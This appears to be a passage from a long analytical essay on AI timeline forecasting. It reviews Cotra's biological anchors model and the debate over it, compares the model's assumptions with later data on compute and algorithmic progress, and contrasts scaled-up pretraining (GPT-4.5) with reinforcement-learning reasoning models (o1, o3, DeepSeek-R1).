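Epoch AI gives the resulting probabilities as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The probability passes 50% in 2052. The remaining 22% is the chance that enough compute stays out of reach all century. Of that, 10 percentage points come from the case in which no anchor is enough, and 12 come from cases in which an anchor is right but nobody can afford the compute it requires by 2100.

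These probabilities are about compute, so Cotra had to make a further judgment to turn them into a forecast of transformative AI. Shortages of data, training environments or human feedback could delay it, as could regulation. It might also come sooner by a route that needs less compute, such as a system that is superhuman in a few important fields and weak in others. She thought these considerations roughly cancelled out around the middle of the century, and rounded her median to 2050.

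The result is sensitive to the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% on Cotra's conservative settings, 18% on her best guess and 45% on her aggressive settings. For 2100 the range is narrower, from 60% to 90%.

### What the forecast assumes about scaling

Cotra's forecast assumes the steady-invention reading of scaling, because it relies on algorithms improving for decades, although her starting question, about the methods of 2020, is close to the fixed-recipe reading. In the medium-horizon example, between 2025 and 2044 spending grows by a factor of about 430, hardware improves by a factor of about 190, and better algorithms cut the compute required by a factor of about 180. Measured in doublings, better algorithms close a little under a third of the gap between affordable and required compute. Without any algorithmic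 progress after 2020, affordable compute would not reach the requirement until about 2066.

The forecast also includes little detail about what the successful method would look like. One approach Cotra described for a long-horizon run would place several copies of a model in rich simulated worlds, where they would compete and cooperate for years of subjective time. The hope was that this would favour general intelligence, as social competition may have done in human evolution. Such a model would learn from its own actions, so it would pass the new-source test for a new paradigm. The compute forecast could therefore be right even if, as critics argue, predicting text will never be enough.

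Cotra distinguished gradual improvements from breakthroughs that could make an otherwise impossible training run feasible, and breakthroughs play a smaller part in her calculation. Epoch AI notes that she thought the model underestimated the chance of transformative AI over long periods, because researchers would probably have found routes by then that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. She thought it overestimated the chance over shorter periods because of unforeseen bottlenecks.

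### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She gave a 15% probability that it would arrive by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the probability by 2036 at 15%.

One reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI, which brings the date forward even if AI improves no faster than before. Training with short horizons also now seemed more likely to be enough, which matters a great deal in her model because the short-horizon anchor's central estimate is 3,000 times lower than the medium-horizon one. Repeating the simplified calculation above with 10³¹ FLOP and her slower rate of algorithmic progress for that anchor gives a crossing in about 2035 instead of 2044. She had also been surprised by how quickly AI had improved since the first report.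 Cotra weighed these reasons for an earlier date against possible regulation, the enormous investment that training would take, and the difficulty of turning new abilities into economic change.

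## The dispute over biological anchors, and how the forecast has held up

Cotra's 2022 revision changed some of the inputs to her forecast but kept the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, had already rejected that method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), an imaginary dialogue with forecasters from 1988 to 2020. He expected AGI earlier than Cotra did, but his main objection was that a calculation based on brains gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive.

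### The argument against the method

Yudkowsky's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge.
2. Forecasters can extrapolate computing power. They can't graph the growth of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about how much compute a given level of knowledge saves.
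3. The brain shows how much computation evolution's design uses. An artificial mind will use computation so differently that this figure is no guide to what it needs.
4. Researchers look for the cheapest route, so over several decades they will find methods of a different kind from today's.
5. The compute that today's methods would need is therefore irrelevant to when AGI arrives.

The argument depends on researchers finding a new paradigm. If they don't, the brain may still be a poor basis for an estimate, but the amount of compute that today's methods need would matter a great deal.

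Yudkowsky wrote that if AGI came in 2025, it might use neural networks much like those of 2021, but then Cotra's estimate of the computing power required would have been wrong. If it came in 2040, developers would have had time to reach it by "an algorithmically different approach". In both cases, her median forecast of 2050 would be too late.

Yudkowsky used energy consumption as an example to argue that brains and computers are hard to compare. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We dismiss that comparison because we know how differently brains and chips use energy, and he thought we would also dismiss comparisons of their computation if we knew how brains compute.

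In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky answers that he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more energy and showed insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's energy consumption. The scaling laws show that AI does improve systematically with more computation. The evidence comparing AI with animals is much looser, consisting of comparisons like Cotra's between AlphaStar and a bee.

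### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second, and projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by 2010. They reached it in 2008. Yudkowsky says that Moravec also expected human-level AI in about 2010, and that it did not arrive because having the computing power is different from knowing what to do with it.

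Several commenters on the essay thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed to a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to have the necessary power before 2010, but a $1,000 personal computer to have it only by 2030. Christiano took the forecast to be roughly 2010 to 2030, with wide error bars. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which would mean 2028. If they are right, Moravec's forecast, the best-known supposed failure of its kind, has not yet been proved wrong.

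Yudkowsky also cited Charles Platt's rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule exactly, with a median of 2050. (In 1999, as a teenager, Yudkowsky himself called 2020 the most realistic date.) Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule closely. His own median was forty years away, and some people he knew estimated fifteen years or less after reading Cotra's report.

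Karnofsky added that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades by his own expectations, and even more so by Yudkowsky's. That seems right, since someone who said "thirty years" in 2000 was correct if AGI arrives around 2030. Platt's rule is a reason to suspect that forecasters adjust their inputs until the answer sounds reasonable, but we have to check the inputs to find out whether they did.

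### An upper limit, if current methods can work

Karnofsky's main defence was that critics had mistaken the forecast's purpose. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI through one enormous run of trial and error on very long tasks, as in Cotra's calculation. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take over broader work. He also agreed that compute was probably not the only obstacle.

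Karnofsky still found the calculation useful because it estimates the cost of one very expensive route to transformative AI. By the time a developer can afford that route, somebody will probably have built transformative AI by that route or a cheaper one, so a new paradigm could only bring the date forward. He put the probability of transformative AI at 10% or more by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thought a new paradigm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could arrive by 2036, but saw no particular reason to expect one so soon.

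Cotra's report contains the same argument, in passages that Karnofsky quotes. She nevertheless treated her probabilities as central estimates and not as minimums.

The argument is a good answer to the charge of irrelevance if the compute-heavy route would work. Yudkowsky doubted it. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with existing methods, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design would probably work, given decades of further invention. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, thought 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough even with 2020 algorithms, and reported that Cotra put the chance at 50%.

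The rest of the dispute depends on whether a scaled-up version of present methods would eventually produce transformative AI. If it would, the anchors give a rough latest date for its arrival, whatever else researchers invent in the meantime. Otherwise, more compute will not be enough, and a new paradigm is necessary.

Events since 2021 favour Karnofsky on this point, though they don't settle it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes how OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen well below GPT-4's. But OpenAI's recent models don't have the exact design Yudkowsky was discussing, and no developer is known to have trained a network with the 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters of Cotra's central estimate. Yudkowsky said of the new figures that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

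### Can a rate of progress stand in for new methods?

Cotra's model allowed for new methods by lowering the compute requirement at a steady rate. Yudkowsky tested this assumption by applying it to past systems, and he didn't find the results believable. If the requirement halves every two to three years, the methods available just before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute. The methods of 2006 should have been enough to reach professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players.

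Later measurements support him on GPT-2 and show that Cotra's rate was too slow. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 77 at 2017 levels of compute. Even Ho and colleagues' lower estimate for the transformer is about 7.

A faster rate would fix that problem, but Yudkowsky also argued that no single rate can describe a change of method. Chess shows why this is hard to settle. According to tests reported by a commenter on his essay, modern chess algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000, so by that measure hardware mattered much more than software. But the old algorithms could not have reached the playing strength of 2015 with any practical amount of compute,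 so software mattered more at that level.

Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested that every algorithm has a range of compute over which it keeps improving, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Progress could then look smooth across several paradigms, as long as researchers found each new algorithm at about the time the old one stopped improving. Vanessa Kosoy asked why a single smooth curve should persist across very different algorithms. Carl Shulman had defended giving compute the most attention, on the grounds that it has grown by many orders of magnitude while research labour has grown by only a few. Kosoy objected that even a constant number of researchers produces a growing stock of knowledge.

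Alexander (2022) reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* and made fun of the idea that every invention is only a gain in efficiency. He imagines a Victorian scientist who treats space travel as a matter of better ships. In principle, one could stand a long enough ship on its end and climb it into space, so on this view a rocket is just a more efficient ship. The scientist is right in a sense, but couldn't have used the growth of ships to predict the rocket.

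The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism, which Alexander describes in a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. Nostalgebraist thought the forecast was mostly a restatement of Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. If computing keeps getting cheaper, any amount of it eventually becomes affordable, even the amount needed to repeat the whole of evolution.

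That overstates the role of hardware. In the medium-horizon calculation, cheaper chips close only about a third of the gap between affordable and required compute, and higher spending and better algorithms close the rest. Nostalgebraist's side complaint that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things has held up better. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

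### How the inputs turned out

Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model in 2023. It tracks effective compute and adds a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates that Davidson and Cotra had assumed with Epoch AI's data. The table gives the yearly multiples from that comparison, as Astral Codex Ten reports them. The figure of 2.8 is the forecasters' total divided by their figure for algorithms.

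| Yearly growth in | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Over six years, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2,200 at the forecasters' rate and about 1.5 million at Epoch's. Measured in doublings, roughly three quarters of the error comes from the forecast of algorithmic progress. The forecasters also did not account for companies lengthening their training runs.

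Cotra based her figure for algorithms mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition. The study found that the compute needed for the task halved every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year, which she lowered to 1.3. Her adjustment explains about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the choice of task explains the rest. Later research found that algorithms improve about ten times faster on some tasks than on others. Alexander argues that matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains.

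Epoch's threefold figure is also uncertain, since estimates for language models vary widely. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of that figure reflects old inventions that became more valuable as budgets grew.

When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave AGI in 2030. Alexander concludes that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to what people now expect. The simplified medium-horizon calculation, which reached 2044, suggests that a second assumption also has to change. Cotra assumed that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed to train transformative AI by at most 1,000-fold. They reach this limit in 2040 at her rate of progress, and in 2026 at threefold a year. Affordable compute still doesn't meet the requirement until 2044 at the faster rate, because it is the only thing growing after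 the limit is reached.

Removing the limit moves the crossing to about 2032. If training compute also grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, the crossing comes in about 2030, as in Crox's version of Davidson's model. By then, better algorithms would have cut the requirement about 80,000-fold, and the training run would cost about $200 billion at the hardware prices Cotra projected.

Cotra's limits on total algorithmic progress were therefore as important a mistake as the rate she assumed. She allowed only a 100-fold improvement for the short-horizon anchor, which threefold yearly gains would have passed in 2024. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, had warned in 2022 that her model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities like these instead of ranges. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

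### Can the growth continue?

A date of 2030 also depends on chip supply keeping up. In a 2025 interview with Transformer, Epoch's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of that year. By his figures, a pretraining run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would have needed about 800,000 then-current chips for months. He thought it was unrealistic to release a model a hundred times larger every two years, which would take tenfold annual growth in capacity. Every three years might be feasible, but would still take nearly fivefold annual growth. At 3.6-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 3.6 years.

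Davidson's feedback loop could partly make up for slower growth in chips. In February 2026, Alexander wrote that AI had barely begun to speed up its own development. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

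Other estimates of the speed-up are lower. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimates that AI engineering help makes overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because writing code is one part of research and researchers also need compute for experiments. METR had access to internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Cotra, whose 2020 model didn't include AI speeding up AI research, now works at METR and read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

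### Below 10²⁶ FLOP

Training runs have stayed smaller than one might expect from the growth in capability. In December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. IT之家 reports that many took far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

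Cotra's assumptions about spending and hardware imply that a developer could afford about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for its largest run in 2026, so most Claude models used less than a seventh of that. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" means Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. He guesses that the company's next large run, due to start in January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is close to the 1.4 × 10²⁷ that Cotra's trend gives for 2027.

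The anchors assume the methods of 2020, so a fair comparison must multiply the compute of 2026 by the gains from six years of algorithmic progress. Without that adjustment, 10²⁶ FLOP is far below every anchor. It is a hundredth of the central estimate for the lifetime anchor, a hundred-thousandth of the short-horizon one and about a 300-millionth of the medium-horizon one. The table shows the adjusted comparison for four of the yearly rates of progress researchers have proposed.

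| Yearly gain from algorithms | 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 equals, with 2020 methods | Anchors whose central estimate it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra and Davidson) | 5 × 10²⁶ | None |
| 3-fold (Epoch AI's data) | 7 × 10²⁸ | Lifetime |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 4 × 10²⁹ | Lifetime |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess, with post-training) | 10³² | Lifetime, short horizon |

The same training run could therefore be one twenty-thousandth of the short-horizon requirement or ten times it, depending on a rate that nobody has measured well. AI has not yet raised economic growth tenfold, which was Cotra's criterion for transformative AI. If the run was ten times the requirement, the lack of such growth is some evidence that the short-horizon estimate was too low, though even a good enough model would take time to affect the economy.

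Algorithms now also account for more of the progress than Cotra expected. Measured in doublings, they made up about 20% of the growth in effective compute in her and Davidson's forecasts, but 46% in Epoch's data. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for their current share of overall progress. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks outsiders overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much of its recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so the industry as a whole may depend more on compute than Anthropic's figures suggest.

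### Did the anchor matter?

When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the size of the requirement has surprisingly little effect on the date. The corrected calculation gives 2030, and making the requirement 1,000 times lower or higher would shift that by just under three years, to about 2027 or 2033. Similarly, Alexander found that dropping every anchor from the original model except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

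The match between the corrected forecast and current opinion is weak evidence that the brain was the right basis for estimating the compute AGI needs. Alexander puts current expectations for AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and very different compute estimates would also have produced a date in that range. Those expectations are themselves forecasts and could be wrong in the same way. Yudkowsky was largely right that the number taken from biology did little to determine the date. Karnofsky's use of the anchors holds up better, because he needed only a rough idea of how much compute would be plenty.

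Yudkowsky's prediction about method has done less well so far. Alexander finds no change as large as Yudkowsky expected, and regards the reasoning models of 2024 as an interesting change but too small to count. They would count under the new-source test, because they learn from their own attempts. Yudkowsky had also reasoned that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed early or because researchers would replace it. Alexander thinks the first is happening.

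Cotra gave better methods a small and strictly limited role in her forecast, but nearly half of the measured growth came from them. The forecast's errors therefore count against the fixed-recipe reading of scaling and fit the steady-invention reading well. They are much weaker evidence that steady invention will be enough for transformative AI, because if present methods lack something essential, effective compute could keep growing 10.7-fold a year without supplying it.

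## GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3: a larger model or a new way of training

Between September 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI improved its models in two separate ways. It put more compute into pretraining to produce GPT-4.5, a larger model of the familiar kind. It also used reinforcement learning to produce o1 and o3, its first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that OpenAI builds reasoning models by training an existing base model further. The base for o1 and o3 was probably close to that of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. These four models are the closest public equivalent to an experiment on whether size or a new way of training mattered more.

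### Training by trial and error

OpenAI has published few details of how it trained o1 and o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from its own base model, V3, which has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and first trained a version called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions. Training repeated these steps many thousands of times:

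1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a competition mathematics question or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes sixteen attempts. It picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the attempts differ.
3. A simple program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It does not assess the reasoning, apart from checking that the model has put it in the right format.
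4. The program works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others.
5. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely, with a limit on how far one update can move the model.

The formula for the fourth step is:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the sixteen attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success changes the model more. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes.

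R1-Zero's success rate on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to roughly 10,000, though DeepSeek had not asked for longer ones. Attempts in which the model checked its work or tried another approach succeeded more often, so training made such behaviour more common. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand worked examples at the start of training and further rounds afterwards, and the AIME score reached 79.8%.

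DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with about 2.8 million for training V3. A little over 5% more computing time had greatly raised the AIME score, but this gain depended on a base model that had taken far more computing time to train.

### More compute for each answer

Reasoning models also use much more inference compute. Writing 10,000 tokens takes at least twenty times as much computation as writing 500, and the user or the developer pays for it every time. A tester can use even more compute by having the model answer the same question repeatedly and taking the most common answer. With 64 answers per question, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%, with no change to its parameters.

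So developers can scale two new quantities, the compute for reinforcement learning and the compute for each answer. These work together because the training teaches the model to make use of a long answer. A comparison between o1 and GPT-4o therefore measures their combined effect, as do most published comparisons between reasoning models and their predecessors.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

In his December 2026 post, Kaplan compared the pretraining losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures.

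| Model | Release | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so Claude's 0.279 does not mean that it predicts text better than GPT-4o.)

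OpenAI's reasoning models gained 15.5 and then 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than any of them but scored 12 points below o3. The Claude models followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, gaining 10.5 points at constant loss. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model that could reason at length before answering.

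Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A model that predicts text well will be able to do certain things, but post-training can add a great deal more, and the loss doesn't measure how much.

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points, though the table is often read as evidence against making models larger. Epoch AI finds that the best score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year. At that rate, a 10-point gain would take about twenty months, and GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o. The fall in loss, 0.028, was also respectable by the standards of the time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts OpenAI's average rate of decline from 2022 to early 2026 at about 0.022 a year.

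We can estimate very roughly how much more pretraining it would have taken to match the reasoning models. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among the people who built the model, records that OpenAI used each whole number in the GPT series for a hundredfold increase, which suggests about a tenfold increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If every tenfold increase added 10 points, matching o1 would take 35 times as much pretraining as GPT-4o had, and matching o3 about 160 times. These figures extrapolate from a single step, and the tenfold increase was over GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, so its size may not account for all 10 points. Even so, reinforcement learning clearly took less compute to reach a high index score in 2024.

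Two base models with the same loss may not be equally good starting points for reinforcement learning. OpenAI measures the loss on its own code, and a company could have improved a base model in ways that hardly affect the prediction of code. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also points out that changes such as a different learning-rate schedule at the end of pretraining can make the loss look worse without harming the model that reinforcement learning eventually produces. But a difference in quality that the loss doesn't show would have to be very large to explain 22 points.

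### What the index measures

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* uses item response theory, a method also used to score school examinations, to put models on a single scale even when they have not been run on all the same tests. A model's result on each test depends on the model's ability and the test's difficulty, and the method estimates both at once from a large table of results.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

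chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. If a is 1, a model with ability one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above it succeeds 88% of the time. Epoch then rescales the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

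The zero on this scale is arbitrary, so o3's score of 149 doesn't mean it is 17% more capable than GPT-4o. On any one question, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But the scores can't show whether a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale is as large an improvement in underlying capability as a ten-point gain at the top.

Kaplan used Anthropic's own version of the index, which includes internal tests. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so comparisons between the two companies' models are unreliable. Comparisons among OpenAI's models look sound. Epoch AI's own version gives o1 a score of 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o3 a score of 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5), both close to Anthropic's figures.

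A more serious problem is the choice of tests. Benchmarks need answers that someone can mark, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a program can check, so an index built from benchmarks will tend to favour the abilities this training improves. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.5 for other strengths. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* mentions broader knowledge, fewer false statements, better writing and a more natural manner. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Altman warned at the time that the model "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks". An index with more weight on writing and obscure knowledge might have put GPT-4.5 closer to o1.

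The index also doesn't adjust for answer length. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended reasoning, and found that most of the newer model's gain on several hard tests disappeared when extended reasoning was off. He concludes that inference compute is behind most of the recent progress. His conclusion matters for cost, because longer answers are more expensive to generate, but it is less convincing as an explanation of what caused the progress. R1-Zero couldn't make good use of 10,000 tokens until it was trained to do so, so one can't simply divide the gain between training and answer length.

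### Did training create the ability or draw it out?

Models with the same loss can score differently, but this doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates new ability or elicits ability that pretraining has already created. Pachocki holds that it elicits existing ability. As evidence, he writes in his essay for OpenAI that GPT-4 could already reason productively in written steps, and that this was why the company went on to train reasoning models. He agrees that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

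Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when each had tens or hundreds. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already find, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

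For example, suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises its success rate on A to 100% but lowers its rate on B to zero, because the model now always tries the approach that worked on A. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 11% on average and the trained model 50%. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model still solves 50%, but the base model almost certainly solves both problems, since its chance of missing B every time is 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 0.6%.

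One reply is that a model given hundreds of attempts can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time, and a model's guesses are far better than random. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME however many attempts each model had.

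Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzle that the base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest, which is hard to explain if training only draws out abilities the base model already has. But a model this small may have had more left to learn than GPT-4o did.

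The disagreement is partly about what it means to "have" an ability. If a solution has twenty steps and a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the whole solution in about one attempt in 1,250. If training raises the success rate per step to 98%, it completes two attempts in three. For practical purposes, the trained model can do something that the base model could not. One could say that the base model already had the ability, since a correct solution would turn up in a few thousand tries, but those tries are useful only to someone who can recognise the correct one, and most problems worth solving have no answer key.

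DeepSeek's results suggest that the base model still matters a lot. DeepSeek applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a much smaller 32-billion-parameter base model, which scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps. When DeepSeek trained the same small model to imitate R1's written solutions, it scored 72.6%. So the small model could learn the skill from examples but could not discover it efficiently by trial and error, while the larger one could. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow also reports evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining.

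That supports part of Pachocki's account, but reinforcement learning may still add something of its own. A critic who said in 2025 that pretraining larger versions of GPT-4 would not be enough to produce o3 would have been right in practice.

### How far the new method scales

Reinforcement learning would matter much more to the wider question if it had started another long period of improvement than if it had produced a single jump. Epoch AI looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: its capabilities index, METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, the index of mathematical ability, and a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked how well each predicted the results of later models.

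On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. On Epoch's own index, the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a simpler fit and found that progress became almost twice as fast in April 2024, some months before o1. One would expect a steeper line if developers had found something new to scale.

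WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not have shown up. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Progress at writing or giving good advice may not have sped up nearly as much.

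Epoch cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the other changes that came with it, especially longer answers. The timing of progress at individual companies offers another clue. In November 2026, nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's, and that OpenAI was far enough ahead to set the trend for the whole industry. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. He asks whether this was the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. If so, METR was wrong to credit most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's jump of 7.6 points in February 2025 doesn't quite fit his dates, though a single model can't establish a trend.

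Ord doubts that the method can keep up this pace. OpenAI's launch material for o1 charted its AIME accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning and against the compute used per answer. Accuracy rose steadily with each multiplication of compute in both charts, but the line for training was about half as steep. Ord therefore estimates that a gain that needs 100 times as much compute per answer would need 10,000 times as much in training. He also estimates that an improvement like that from one GPT generation to the next, which took 100 times as much compute in pretraining, takes about a million times as much in reinforcement learning.

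Until 2025 this poor exchange rate hardly mattered, because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget. Suppose it starts at a millionth of the cost of pretraining. A millionfold increase makes the two costs equal, which only doubles the total. Another tenfold increase raises the total from twice the cost of pretraining to 11 times. Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already used up about a millionfold increase. Further gains would then have to come from much larger budgets or from longer answers, which add to the cost of every use.

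He attributes the inefficiency to how little information each attempt provides. In pretraining, a passage of 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 predictions to correct. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single verdict, which carries at most one bit, and only about 0.08 bits on average if the model succeeds 1% of the time. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to be slow at teaching a model facts. But some bits are more valuable than others, since most tokens on a web page have no bearing on whether a proof is correct, which is exactly what the verdict on a proof provides.

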